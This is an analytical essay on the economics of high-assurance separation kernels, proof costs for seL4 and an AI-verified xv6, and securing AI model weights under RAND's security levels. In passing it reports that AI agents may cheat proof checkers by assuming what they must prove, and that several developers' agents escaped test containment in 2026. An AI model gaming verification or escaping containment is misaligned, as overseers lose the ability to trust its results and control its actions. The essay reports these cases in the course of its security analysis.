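The NSA released SELinux in December 2000, after years of research with Secure Computing and the University of Utah on successors to LOCK's mechanism. Linux developers added it to the standard kernel in 2003, and Red Hat turned it on by default in its business version of Linux in 2005. Google began using it in Android in 2013 and has since required phone makers to keep it on. Billions of phones now enforce a form of mandatory access control that Honeywell's engineers developed for a military system.

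Users paid almost nothing for SELinux because it came with an operating system they already had, but many administrators of ordinary servers switched it off when its rules blocked a program they needed. It has worked better on Android, where Google and the phone maker write the rules and the owner normally can't disable them. However, the Linux kernel is still part of the TCB, and a single serious flaw there can let an attacker bypass the rules.

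### Cost, demand and software in the mass market

The table compares who paid for each product, who insisted on strong security, how much code had to be trusted, and who controlled the hardware.

| Product | Who paid | Who required it | Trusted code | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart cards | Chip and card makers, through the price | Governments and card networks | Small | The maker's own chip |
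| Caernarvon | IBM and its partners | Nobody, at EAL7 | About 47,000 lines | A partner's chip |
| OKL4 | Phone and chip makers | Nobody | Around 10,000 lines | Chosen by the maker |
| seL4 in cars | NIO | Nobody, for a proven kernel | Around 10,000 lines | Chosen by NIO |
| Exclaves | Apple | Nobody | Unpublished | Apple's own |
| pKVM | Google | Apparently nobody | Much smaller than Linux | Chips from several makers |
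| Nitro Isolation Engine | Amazon | Nobody | One small component | Amazon's own |
| Sidewinder | Secure Computing | Some government buyers | A whole Unix kernel | Ordinary computers |
| SELinux | The NSA, then Linux companies | Google, for Android phones | The whole Linux kernel | Almost any |

The smart card figures show that a commercial vendor can afford strong evidence if it sells millions of copies of a small product that rarely changes. This rules out the simplest form of the cost argument, that only a defense ministry or an aircraft maker can afford such evidence. Green Hills and Honeywell, by contrast, had high fixed costs and few sales. But the cost argument can't explain why phone makers left OKL4 uncertified. A $10 million evaluation would have come to ten cents a phone, even spread over only 100 million phones.

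Demand better explains which products were certified. Chip makers earned certificates at the levels their customers required, and Caernarvon found no buyers for a higher level. Where customers didn't require a certificate, most manufacturers adopted separation designs without having them evaluated. Google's pKVM is the clearest exception, but it is a single product from one of the world's richest companies, so it doesn't show that ordinary vendors would seek evaluation voluntarily.

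Manufacturers can also recognize assurance more easily than other buyers. Apple's engineers can read all the code in their own kernels, and Apple's reputation suffers if an attacker gets through. Apple can decide that isolation is worth the money without persuading iPhone owners to pay extra for it.

Customers avoided earlier systems because they lacked software, but users of these products don't have to give up familiar programs. Exclaves and pKVM run underneath software people already use, and a bank card runs only programs written for it. Compatibility alone was not enough for LOCK or the VAX kernel to succeed, but customers would have had to choose those as separate products, whereas a phone owner gets the separation without choosing it.

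Control of the hardware also helped. Chip makers, Apple and Amazon design much of their own hardware, so they can get information that evaluators of a PC kernel would have struggled to obtain. pKVM's certificate is more surprising because pKVM has to run on chips from several companies. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the firmware in every Android phone is free of flaws.

### Whether these products count as high assurance

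A defender of the original standards could object that none of these products is high assurance by the A1 standard. OKL4 and Sidewinder had the architecture without the evidence, and SELinux's trusted code is too large to analyze. Smart cards have plenty of evidence behind them, but they do very little. On this view the niche never really widened, because manufacturers adopted separation without paying for A1-level assurance.

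Smart cards have also had serious failures. In 2017 researchers published ROCA, an attack on an Infineon encryption library. The library generated keys with a hidden pattern, so an attacker could calculate some secret keys from the public ones. Evaluators had certified chips with that library at high assurance levels. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) matched 16 certified smart cards to the flaw in the US vulnerability database. The real number was higher, because the database covers smart cards poorly. Another 77 certified products depended on one affected chip, directly or through other components.

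The reuse that made certification cheap also made the flaw hard to trace. In June 2017, an Austrian company affected by ROCA sent EU governments a warning that named two products, but not Estonia's identity card. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with them.

The objection is right about OKL4, Sidewinder and SELinux. If assurance means evidence, they provide separation or access control without high assurance. Apple may have strong evidence for exclaves, but outsiders haven't seen it and so can't judge it.

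Smart cards and pKVM can fairly be called high-assurance products. Independent laboratories tested them against the highest level of attack in the Common Criteria, which is more than most operating systems face. ROCA shows that evaluators can miss a disastrous flaw, but A1 evaluators could have missed one too, since A1 didn't require a proof of the code. Klein points out that EAL7 doesn't require one either. Among products other than smart cards, Janovsky and colleagues found that those with higher EALs had less severe publicly known flaws, though not clearly fewer of them. This correlation may arise because careful vendors choose higher levels.

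Narrow certificates are not unusual for high-assurance products, and INTEGRITY-178B's is an example. A narrow certificate is a weakness only if the buyer relies on something it doesn't cover. A bank that trusts a card to protect a key is relying on what the laboratory tested, but a phone owner who takes pKVM's certificate to mean that Android is secure is relying on something the laboratory didn't test.

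Amazon's component and seL4 have a stronger claim to high assurance because their developers proved properties of the code. But neither has had the government evaluation that an A1 rating also requires, in which a team checks the evidence and attacks the finished product. Customers have to decide whether a proof can make up for the missing evaluation, and vendors whether they can afford to produce one.

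## Whether proof is becoming cheap enough to change the outcome

If the cost of evidence kept high-assurance kernels out of the commercial market, cheaper evidence should allow them to enter it. In the 1980s nobody had proved the code of a general-purpose kernel correct. By 2009 a team in Sydney had done it for a few million dollars, and in 2026 two researchers at MIT did it in 102 days with an AI coding agent. However, the MIT proof omits the property that matters most in a separation kernel, and vendors have to pay for much more than the proof.

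### What the seL4 team proved

The seL4 microkernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Its builders at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished the central proof in July 2009. A program called Isabelle checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the people who wrote it.

The central theorem establishes functional correctness, meaning that the C code for each kernel operation does only what an abstract specification allows. For example, the specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or let the processor idle. The C version takes hundreds of lines, but the theorem guarantees that it never picks a thread that isn't ready.

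Functional correctness rules out buffer overflows and many other flaws that attackers exploit, but it doesn't show that data can't leak between partitions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes how the team later proved this too, after changing the scheduler, whose decisions could pass information between partitions. Extending the functional proof to the compiled program took another two person-years and meant that buyers no longer had to trust the compiler.

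The functional proof of seL4 is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Early users and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144.

The proof covers only one processor core and assumes that the hardware, the assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. It doesn't cover device drivers, which run outside the kernel, or rule out leaks through timing.

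### What each line cost

Several estimates of seL4's cost are in circulation, and they count different things.

| Cost per line | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* | 25 person-years, including tools and abandoned work |
| Under $350 | Klein | The 12 person-years spent on the kernel itself |
| $362 | Klein et al. | 22.7 person-years: the kernel, its functional proof and the tools |
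| $127 | Klein et al. | 8 person-years, their estimate for a similar new kernel |
| $1,000 | Industry rule of thumb | Building and certifying a system at EAL6 |

The range of $200 to $400 comes from *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a paper by staff of General Dynamics and NICTA. The NICTA researchers had built seL4, and General Dynamics sold the related OKL4 kernel, so both had a reason to make proof look affordable.

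The fall from $700 to $362 is mostly an accounting change. Person-years fell by only 9%, but the implied cost of each one dropped from about $240,000 to $140,000.

The comparison with EAL6 is also "not entirely fair", as Klein concedes, because the Common Criteria mostly cover security properties and proof is only part of a certification. The $1,000 figure for EAL6 includes certification, which the seL4 figures leave out. A later comparison used a cost-estimating model, rather than a real project, to put a conventional EAL7 certification at more than 45.9 person-years. It put seL4's code and proofs at 20 person-years, excluding nine spent on general tools.

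The seL4 team wasn't much faster than its predecessors either. Its 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof come to 3.6 lines of C a day, assuming 220 working days a year. The Gypsy specialists of the 1980s managed two to six lines a day, but in a language designed for proof. Better tools let the seL4 team work at about the same speed on a harder job, proving a fast kernel written in ordinary C.

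Potts and colleagues, including Gerwin Klein and Gernot Heiser, wrote in 2014 that "affordability is no longer a barrier to security". Klein had led the proof work, but a slide in his *Proof Engineering* (2016) listed projects of this kind under the heading "Too Expensive". Heiser was more hopeful. In a 2016 blog post, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, he wrote that a comparable unverified kernel had been only two to three times cheaper, and that his group was still working to close the gap.

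### Boeing's helicopter

A buyer can also reuse seL4's proof. DARPA tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS). In 2013 it hired professional testers to attack Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter. They gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on seL4. In simplified form, they did it in three steps:

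1. They moved the existing Linux software into one virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself.
2. They split that software into several virtual machines connected by narrow channels.
3. They replaced communications, encryption and mission management with small programs that run directly on seL4, and left the camera and Wi-Fi software on Linux.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The testers had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

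This is good evidence that engineers without training in formal methods can add separation to an existing product. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because the flight tested whether a compromised camera could disturb the aircraft, not whether it could leak data through timing. The argument that the whole system was secure was also informal.

The cost of the retrofit is unclear. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that verified systems can cost less than traditionally tested ones, and that reusing existing proofs cuts the proof effort for a new system from years to weeks. But it doesn't give the helicopter's budget or the hours Boeing's engineers spent, and a company planning a similar retrofit would need both.

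### Every change reopens the proof

Changing a kernel's code can break its proof. The seL4 team automatically rechecks its proofs after every change to find the parts that no longer hold, but specialists then have to repair those parts.

Klein et al. recorded some of that effort. Small optimizations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A faster path for messages between programs took five person-months, and a redesigned scheduler took nine. The team left some other changes unverified, and its fastest version handled a message in 188 processor cycles, compared with 227 for the verified one. The gap remained partly because repeating the proof wasn't worth it for small gains on one type of processor.

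This is still better than the old certification process, in which evaluators had to work out by hand what a change affected. But it means a vendor needs proof specialists for as long as it sells the product.

### Language models on seL4's theorems

Language models might take over much of the work of writing proofs. Researchers often test a model by hiding the human proof of an existing seL4 theorem and asking for a new proof. Isabelle then accepts or rejects the answer, so a model can't pass with a proof that merely looks convincing.

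*Selene* (Zhang, Lu and Duan, 2024) introduced the first such benchmark. In early 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues) reported much higher success rates.

| Benchmark | Model | Theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Selene* | GPT-4 | 340 | 27% |
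| Zhang and colleagues | A small model trained on seL4 proofs | 660 | 52% |
| He and colleagues | A small model trained on seL4 proofs, with a search program | About 2,800 | 78% |

The three groups used different sets of theorems, so the table doesn't measure progress exactly. The last result also comes partly from older tools. The search program discards steps that lead to a counterexample and, when it gets stuck, calls Sledgehammer, an automatic prover that isn't a language model. Sledgehammer alone proved 40% of the same theorems.

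The 78% also overstates how much work the system can do, because many of the theorems are easy. The system proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The human proofs it could replace made up 36% of the total proof length. He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save experts 71% of their effort, but they simulated this by giving it the opening lines of finished human proofs. A real expert would have to find those lines first, and the average counts a one-line proof as much as a very long one.

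A model's success in pure mathematics is a poor guide to how well it can prove properties of real systems. Zhang and colleagues point out that miniF2F, the usual benchmark for theorem proving, consists mainly of mathematical problems. Proofs about real systems tend to be longer and depend on many definitions and intermediate results that the project's own engineers wrote, and a model that is good at mathematics may never have seen these.

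Models have the same difficulty with Verus, a proof tool for programs written in Rust. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a system called AutoVerus passed 91% of its tests on single functions. *KVerus* (2026) reports that a different system succeeded 51% of the time when a proof depended on code elsewhere in a project. That system also wrote 21% of the proof code for CortenMM, a memory manager for an operating system, and verified 23 previously unverified functions, though people still had to review its proofs.

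Researchers have also started to test proof maintenance. *PROMISE* (2026) uses 223 theorems from seL4 because that project keeps changing and its proofs have to stay valid. *VerusWeave* (2026) tests whether agents can repair proofs about concurrent code, in which several threads run at once. It has 75 small tasks and 17 based on complete modules.

### A Unix kernel in 102 days

All of these tests start from theorems or specifications that people had already written. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), at MIT, started with only an idea and a working kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they used the agent Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix kernel used in teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and its programmers did not write it with proof in mind.

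The proof covers several things that seL4's original proof assumed or left out. The kernel runs on multiple cores, and the theorem applies to the compiled program, including the boot code, the assembly and the disk driver. The theorem also covers the file system, even if the power fails. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor.

Even if both researchers worked on nothing else for 102 days, they spent just over half a person-year. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on its functional proof and tools. Part of the difference comes from two decades of improvement in tools and from the researchers' experience, since both had helped build a verified file system years earlier. But the agent probably accounts for most of it, because the finished proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of kernel code, and two people could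 hardly have typed that much in that time.

For a buyer of separation, the most serious gap is that the xv6 proof doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another or learning about the other process. The seL4 team did rule this out for its kernel, except through timing. The xv6 proof also doesn't guarantee that programs keep making progress, and it assumes particular rules for how cores see each other's writes to memory.

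### A 10,000-line kernel over five years

The effect on a vendor's budget depends on how often the kernel changes. Suppose specialists cost $140,000 a year, the rate implied by seL4's $362 per line. Suppose also that each year the vendor makes one change as large as seL4's new scheduler, one as large as its faster message path, and 20 one-day changes that take two and a half days each to verify. Verifying all of these at the seL4 team's pace would take about 16.5 person-months a year.

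The third row below assumes that a language model saves 36% of the labor, the share of proof lines that He and colleagues' system could replace. The last row assumes that both MIT researchers worked full time and that the effort of re-proving falls in the same proportion as the effort of the first proof, to about one-eighth of that in the second row.

| Rate | First proof | Re-proving, per year | Total over five years |
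|---|---|---|---|
| seL4's actual effort | $3.3 million | $190,000 | $4.3 million |
| The seL4 team's estimate for a new kernel | $970,000 | $190,000 | $1.9 million |
| The same, with a model saving 36% | $620,000 | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| The xv6 project's effort | $120,000 | $23,000 | $235,000 |

In the second row, five years of re-proving cost as much as the first proof, so a tool that only helps with new proofs would lower only half of the cost. The last row is the least certain, since it leaves out the fees for using the model and assumes that agents repair proofs as well as they write them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole proof from the Rocq proof checker to Lean, another proof checker, which is some evidence for that assumption.

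The last row also excludes any proof of confidentiality. The seL4 team spent 4.1 person-years on its security proofs. At that rate, having people write similar proofs for a 10,000-line kernel would cost about $660,000 and raise the five-year total to about $900,000. An agent might do it for much less, but the xv6 project didn't test that.

Even so, the saving would matter to a vendor with few customers. Spread over 100 machines, the five-year cost falls from $43,000 per machine in the first row to $2,350 in the last.

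### Getting the specification right

A proof is useful only if its theorem describes what the customer needs, and cheaper proof helps less with getting the theorem right. The seL4 team wrote its abstract specification in four person-months, but the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes to it. Many of the changes this stage required corrected design mistakes. An agent that attempts a proof overnight could expose such mistakes much sooner.

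However, somebody still has to choose the theorem. Before the seL4 team could prove confidentiality, it spent 18.5 person-months rewriting parts of the specification and updating the existing proofs. The confidentiality proofs themselves took 20.4 person-months. In the xv6 project, the agent wrote the proofs and some of the specifications, but the researchers laid out the plan and were heavily involved in designing the layers between the hardware and the final theorem. Their instructions to the agent were about three times as long as their paper.

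Even if the agent made no mistakes, it could still have produced the wrong product for some customers. A military office that bought xv6 because it was "verified" might assume that secret data stays in its own process, but nobody has proved that it does. The first proofs for the Standard Mail Guard had a similar gap.

### Convincing an evaluator

A program checks the 1.6 million lines of proof, so an evaluator doesn't have to read them. Klein argued that evaluators could concentrate on the specification, the security properties and the mathematical model underlying the proof. They could check a model of the C language once and reuse it for many products.

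AI-written proofs need one more check, because an agent may satisfy the proof tool by cheating, for instance by assuming the statement it was supposed to prove. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) warned its agents not to cheat and gave them a program that detects cheating. Evaluators could run such a program themselves, so the problem is probably manageable.

The hardware is harder to model. The error in the official RISC-V model shows that even a carefully maintained description of a processor can be wrong, and a flawless proof based on it could give false confidence. The xv6 researchers modeled a computer with a disk controller and two serial ports, which is far simpler than the PCs the NSA had struggled with. An agent can't prove much about a chip if the manufacturer won't disclose how it works.

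Besides a proof, evaluators want test results, design documents, a vulnerability analysis and a product they can attack. Formal work took less than a fifth of the effort on LOCK and Caernarvon, so most of the cost of either project would have remained even if proof had been free. Potts and colleagues complained that certification schemes still required tests that a proof had made redundant, so vendors could end up paying for both the proof and the tests.

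The delay might shrink even less. Green Hills waited more than three years for its first SKPP certificate, and cheap proof doesn't add government analysts or speed up their work.

### Proof that buyers can already have for free

The history of seL4 is evidence that the price of proof is not the main barrier. The kernel and its proofs are open source, so a company can use about 20 person-years of work without paying for it. Boeing's engineers showed they could build on seL4, and NIO has put it in cars. But it has not become common in offices or data centers.

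Part of the reason may be that seL4's free proof didn't cover the computers that buyers had. When *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* appeared, seL4 ran on seven processor architectures, but the complete set of proofs was current for only one, the 32-bit ARMv7. A company with Intel servers could use the kernel but not the full proof. Cheaper proof would make it more practical to verify the kernel on new processors and on multiple cores.

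Automated proof could also ease the shortage of software. The same article called for a library of verified parts, including file systems, network stacks and drivers. The xv6 proof already includes a simple file system and a disk driver. If agents can also verify a network stack or a display manager, a small vendor could offer the parts that MILS customers lacked.

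## Whether AI developers have a reason to adopt them

Cheaper proof lowers a vendor's costs, but the vendor still needs customers. The companies that build the most capable AI models seem likelier to buy than the banks and offices that ignored A1 systems, because they own something foreign intelligence services would like to steal and can afford to protect it. But a developer may want strong isolation without wanting a separation kernel or an outside evaluation of one. The most detailed plan so far relies on separate networks and special chips for most of its isolation.

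### Model weights and RAND's five security levels

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of all its training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy costs less than half a cent for about 750 words, and the developer can no longer restrict or monitor its use.

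RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the isolation it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls on sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
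| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights; access only through a restricted interface |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware |

Confidential computing uses processor features to isolate a program's memory from the operating system. An attacker who takes over the operating system still can't read a model's weights in that memory.

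Parts of RAND's recommendations resemble the Orange Book. At SL3, the code that touches the weights should be simple and use as little outside software as possible, which is close to Anderson's condition that a reference monitor be small enough to analyze. From SL4 up, however, RAND no longer relies on software assurances at the most critical points and wants developers to build the protection into hardware. Its overview of SL5 lists formal verification for hardware but not for an operating system. The overview also limits software to what the developer wrote or got from an extremely reliable source, and a formally verified kernel might qualify.

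RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Neither view gives a developer much reason to buy a separation kernel.

A kernel also blocks only some of the 38 attack routes. It does nothing to stop a bribed engineer with legitimate access, and RAND warns that extra spending on defenses against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in defenses against another. A security chief with a fixed budget may reasonably give the kernel low priority.

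### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed successor to RAND's benchmark. It is a draft published for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though that doesn't mean they endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

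The draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, so much of their value comes from internal work rather than serving customers.

The protection has several layers, starting from the weights:

1. The weights are in plain form only inside accelerators, the chips that do a model's calculations. The accelerator decides which of its memory the host computer can read, and the host can't overrule it.
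2. The accelerators sit in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network in one building that runs only tested and signed code.
3. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks.
4. The enclave belongs to a larger network with no outside connections, where staff and AI models run experiments.

The draft doesn't name a separation kernel or call for a proof about the host's operating system. Like the Turnstile guard, the design relies mainly on separate machines. It is also meant to remove the host from the trusted computing base, since the accelerator is supposed to protect the weights even if an attacker fully controls the host. If that works, a proof about the host's kernel adds much less.

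This protection may be incomplete, because an attacker who controls the host could give the accelerator a series of permitted operations that together leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the accelerator's firmware could check the order of operations, or that developers could run only verified combined programs. In both cases the most important evidence is about the accelerator, so developers need assurance from chip makers such as Nvidia more than from kernel vendors such as Green Hills.

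Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, depend on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory. Commercial chipmakers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Developers have to ask for better features years before a chip goes into production.

Developers also lack aircraft makers' reason for sharing hardware. A large model fills many accelerators by itself, so its owner saves little by running secret and public work on the same processor and can give the enclave its own racks. That alone doesn't rule out evaluation, since smart card makers had their products evaluated without any such saving.

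### Why weights are easier to contain than state secrets

A1 developers had to search for covert channels because a military secret can be very short. A leak of 1,000 bits a second would give away a set of missile coordinates almost immediately. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them out at that rate would take about 500 years.

This is why the draft emphasizes a speed limit so heavily. If the developer wants the theft of those 2 terabytes to take at least a year, the link out of the enclave can carry at most about 63,000 bytes a second. At four bytes per token (the fragments of words that models produce), that allows 1.4 billion tokens a day, or 2.7 million answers of 500 tokens each. That might be enough for the company's own researchers but not for a popular chatbot.

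A limit like this needs far less evidence than a separation kernel does. The evaluator has to check that one simple device enforces the rate and that no other path leads out, but doesn't need proof that nothing leaks. RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits, though, with some calling them extremely useful and others considering them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

The speed limit doesn't protect small secrets. A thief who steals one of the encrypted disks that carry weights between buildings needs only the key, which is perhaps 256 bits long and would leak in about a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits a second. So the system that holds the keys needs the kind of assurance that the limit makes unnecessary elsewhere. RAND recommended developing devices for this setting modeled on hardware security modules. Such devices, which are more like smart cards than servers, store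 keys and use them without revealing them.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to discoveries about how to train better models, and mainly recommends limiting where complete insights are kept and who needs to know them. A separation kernel could keep two research projects apart on one machine. Research ideas are small too, so a covert channel between the projects would be a serious problem. But an engineer can also remember an idea and leak it, so the kernel would protect against only part of the danger.

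### Where a verified host might fit

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is the work closest to MILS. It proposes SL5 facilities that run models but don't train them. The design divides the system into strict partitions and connects some of them with data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. It also uses formally verified protocols for communication between partitions.

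RAND now believes developers can build such a facility with proven technology. That is a big change from 2024, but it applies to a much narrower product. The facility has limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These conditions suited separation kernels before, and the customers for two of the three uses would mostly be governments. The design is therefore weak evidence that ordinary commercial AI services would adopt a similar one.

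Interest in a verified host also comes from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how inspectors could check a country's AI computers, which would require software that both sides trust. It suggests that engineers could verify a small operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) built only for AI work. This is still a proposal, but the same software would also help protect model weights, so it might be easier to fund because a second group would have a reason to pay for the verification.

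AI agents are probably the best reason for developers to adopt stronger separation software. In 2026, several developers' agents escaped the environments meant to contain them during tests, which put pressure on the companies to isolate them better. The SL5 draft lets models write and run experiments outside the enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines, without a full human review of the code. This is close to the problem the Air Force had with time-sharing around 1970, and a verified hypervisor would suit it well. But a developer could also give the agents separate computers. The draft also leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later versions.

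### What developers have promised

AI developers rarely say which security level they have reached. In an undated talk, *Security*, the head of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, and that a few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This is one person's estimate, but few outsiders are better placed to make it.

The companies' own documents are consistent with it. The ASL-3 security standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025 was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not state programs that specifically target the company. At the same time, Anthropic introduced early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 used RAND's scale and recommended roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.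 The SL5 Task Force recommends one level higher for a company approaching that point.

These documents describe the attackers a developer wants to stop or the measures it will take, but they don't promise a certificate or an independently evaluated kernel.

Anthropic has also worked on isolation with the security company Irregular. Their white paper, *Confidential Inference Paper*, sets out principles for using confidential computing to protect a model's weights and its users' data while the model is running. So at least one developer wants to isolate weights from the surrounding software and is exploring processor features as a way to do it.

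### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act doesn't name a security level or an evaluated product, though a regulator could eventually interpret "adequate" strictly. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but lets them choose the measures. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on developers' own written plans.

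The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor can check that a company follows its own security plan without examining whether the host isolates the weights.

Technical standards are still at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, analyzes threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST write security standards for frontier developers, including multi-person approval for access and checks that nobody has altered the weights, but these standards would also be voluntary.

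Formal verification has made more progress under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which isn't about AI. The act sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU and applies in full from December 2027. In *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation reports on her contributions to the act's draft standard for operating systems. The drafters accepted three new entries that use formal verification to establish correctness, integrity and confidentiality. Before that, the maker of a formally verified kernel would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that scans source code for memory errors.

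The change should make seL4 easier to sell in Europe. But the act covers products that companies put on the market, so it gives an AI developer little reason to replace the host software it uses internally. The standard was also still a draft in 2026.

Insurers and large customers could require evaluated isolation by contract, as the payment card networks do for chips. Government customers are the most likely to do this because they already have rules and inspectors for classified work.

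### The developer's own calculation

An AI developer has advantages as a buyer that Honeywell's customers lacked. It owns the asset and loses money if someone steals it. If it builds its own isolation, as Apple does, it also avoids the "lemons" problem.

The AI industry can also afford the proof. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The highest five-year cost estimate for a small proven kernel, $4.3 million, is less than a thousandth of one percent of that. Not all of these firms are leading model developers, and some leading developers rent much of their computing. But a company that rents from Amazon may get a verified isolation component without asking for it.

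Developers will also sometimes accept delays for security. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused those parts of its internal work on a new model, Astra, that did not meet strengthened security controls. Few companies in the 1980s would have stopped their most important project for such a reason. The pause shows that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but it does not show that OpenAI would buy high-assurance products, because a company can meet its own controls and resume work without outside evaluation.

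The financial argument leaves out the largest drawback, which is slower research. Staff in an SL5 enclave can't write and test code interactively, and they have to carry disks to move large files. When a developer weighs this drawback against the risk of theft, it counts only its own losses, although much of the damage would fall on others. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that theft and sabotage threaten national security as well as valuable intellectual property.

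Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. Isolation that lowers the chance of theft from 30% to 10% is worth $2 billion to the developer and $20 billion in total. If it costs $5 billion, including the delay to research, the developer would lose money by adopting it even though the public would gain. These numbers are invented, but the developer's benefit falls well short of the total benefit whenever outsiders bear a large share of the harm.

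Competition widens that gap. A developer that isolates its researchers while its rivals don't may fall behind, and thieves can still steal a similar model from a rival. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

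So developers have good reason to pay for isolation that slows their systems only slightly, such as confidential computing or a verified component that runs underneath their existing software. They have much less reason to pay for the rest of SL5, or for a certificate that no customer or regulator asks to see. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level. He led the RAND report, so he is not a neutral judge. But if much of the benefit goes to the public, it is fair to argue that the public should pay part of the cost.

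### A mandate stronger than "C2 by '92"

Vendors could satisfy "C2 by '92" with products they already sold, and AI developers could probably comply in much the same way with a law that required "adequate" security or SL3. A stronger mandate would have to specify several things that earlier mandates left open or got wrong.

| What the mandate should specify | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Protection against state attackers, at SL4 or SL5 | Agencies met the C2 rule with standard operating systems |
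| The exact boundary to examine, such as the one between an accelerator and its host | Windows 2000 earned EAL4 against a profile that assumed users were not hostile |
| Evaluation of the system as the developer runs it | Windows NT's C2 rating covered a machine with no network connection |
| How soon evaluators must check each change | The NSA could not keep certificates current on ordinary PCs |
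| One deadline for all developers, with no private waivers | Agencies asked for strong security and then dropped the requirement |

The mandate would also have to specify who the evaluators are. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief accredit its facilities, but Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. A chief who reports to the same executives as the research staff will be under pressure to approve. Outside evaluators would need the source code, access to the chip designs, and permission to attack the running system. Somebody would also have to train and pay enough of them.

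Any law should require a result rather than a particular product. A developer could comply with a law requiring separation kernels by installing one on every host, and still leave the accelerators' memory open to a hostile network card. If the law instead required that nobody who controls the host can read the weights, the developer could use a kernel, a chip feature or separate machines, and evaluators would test whether the choice worked.

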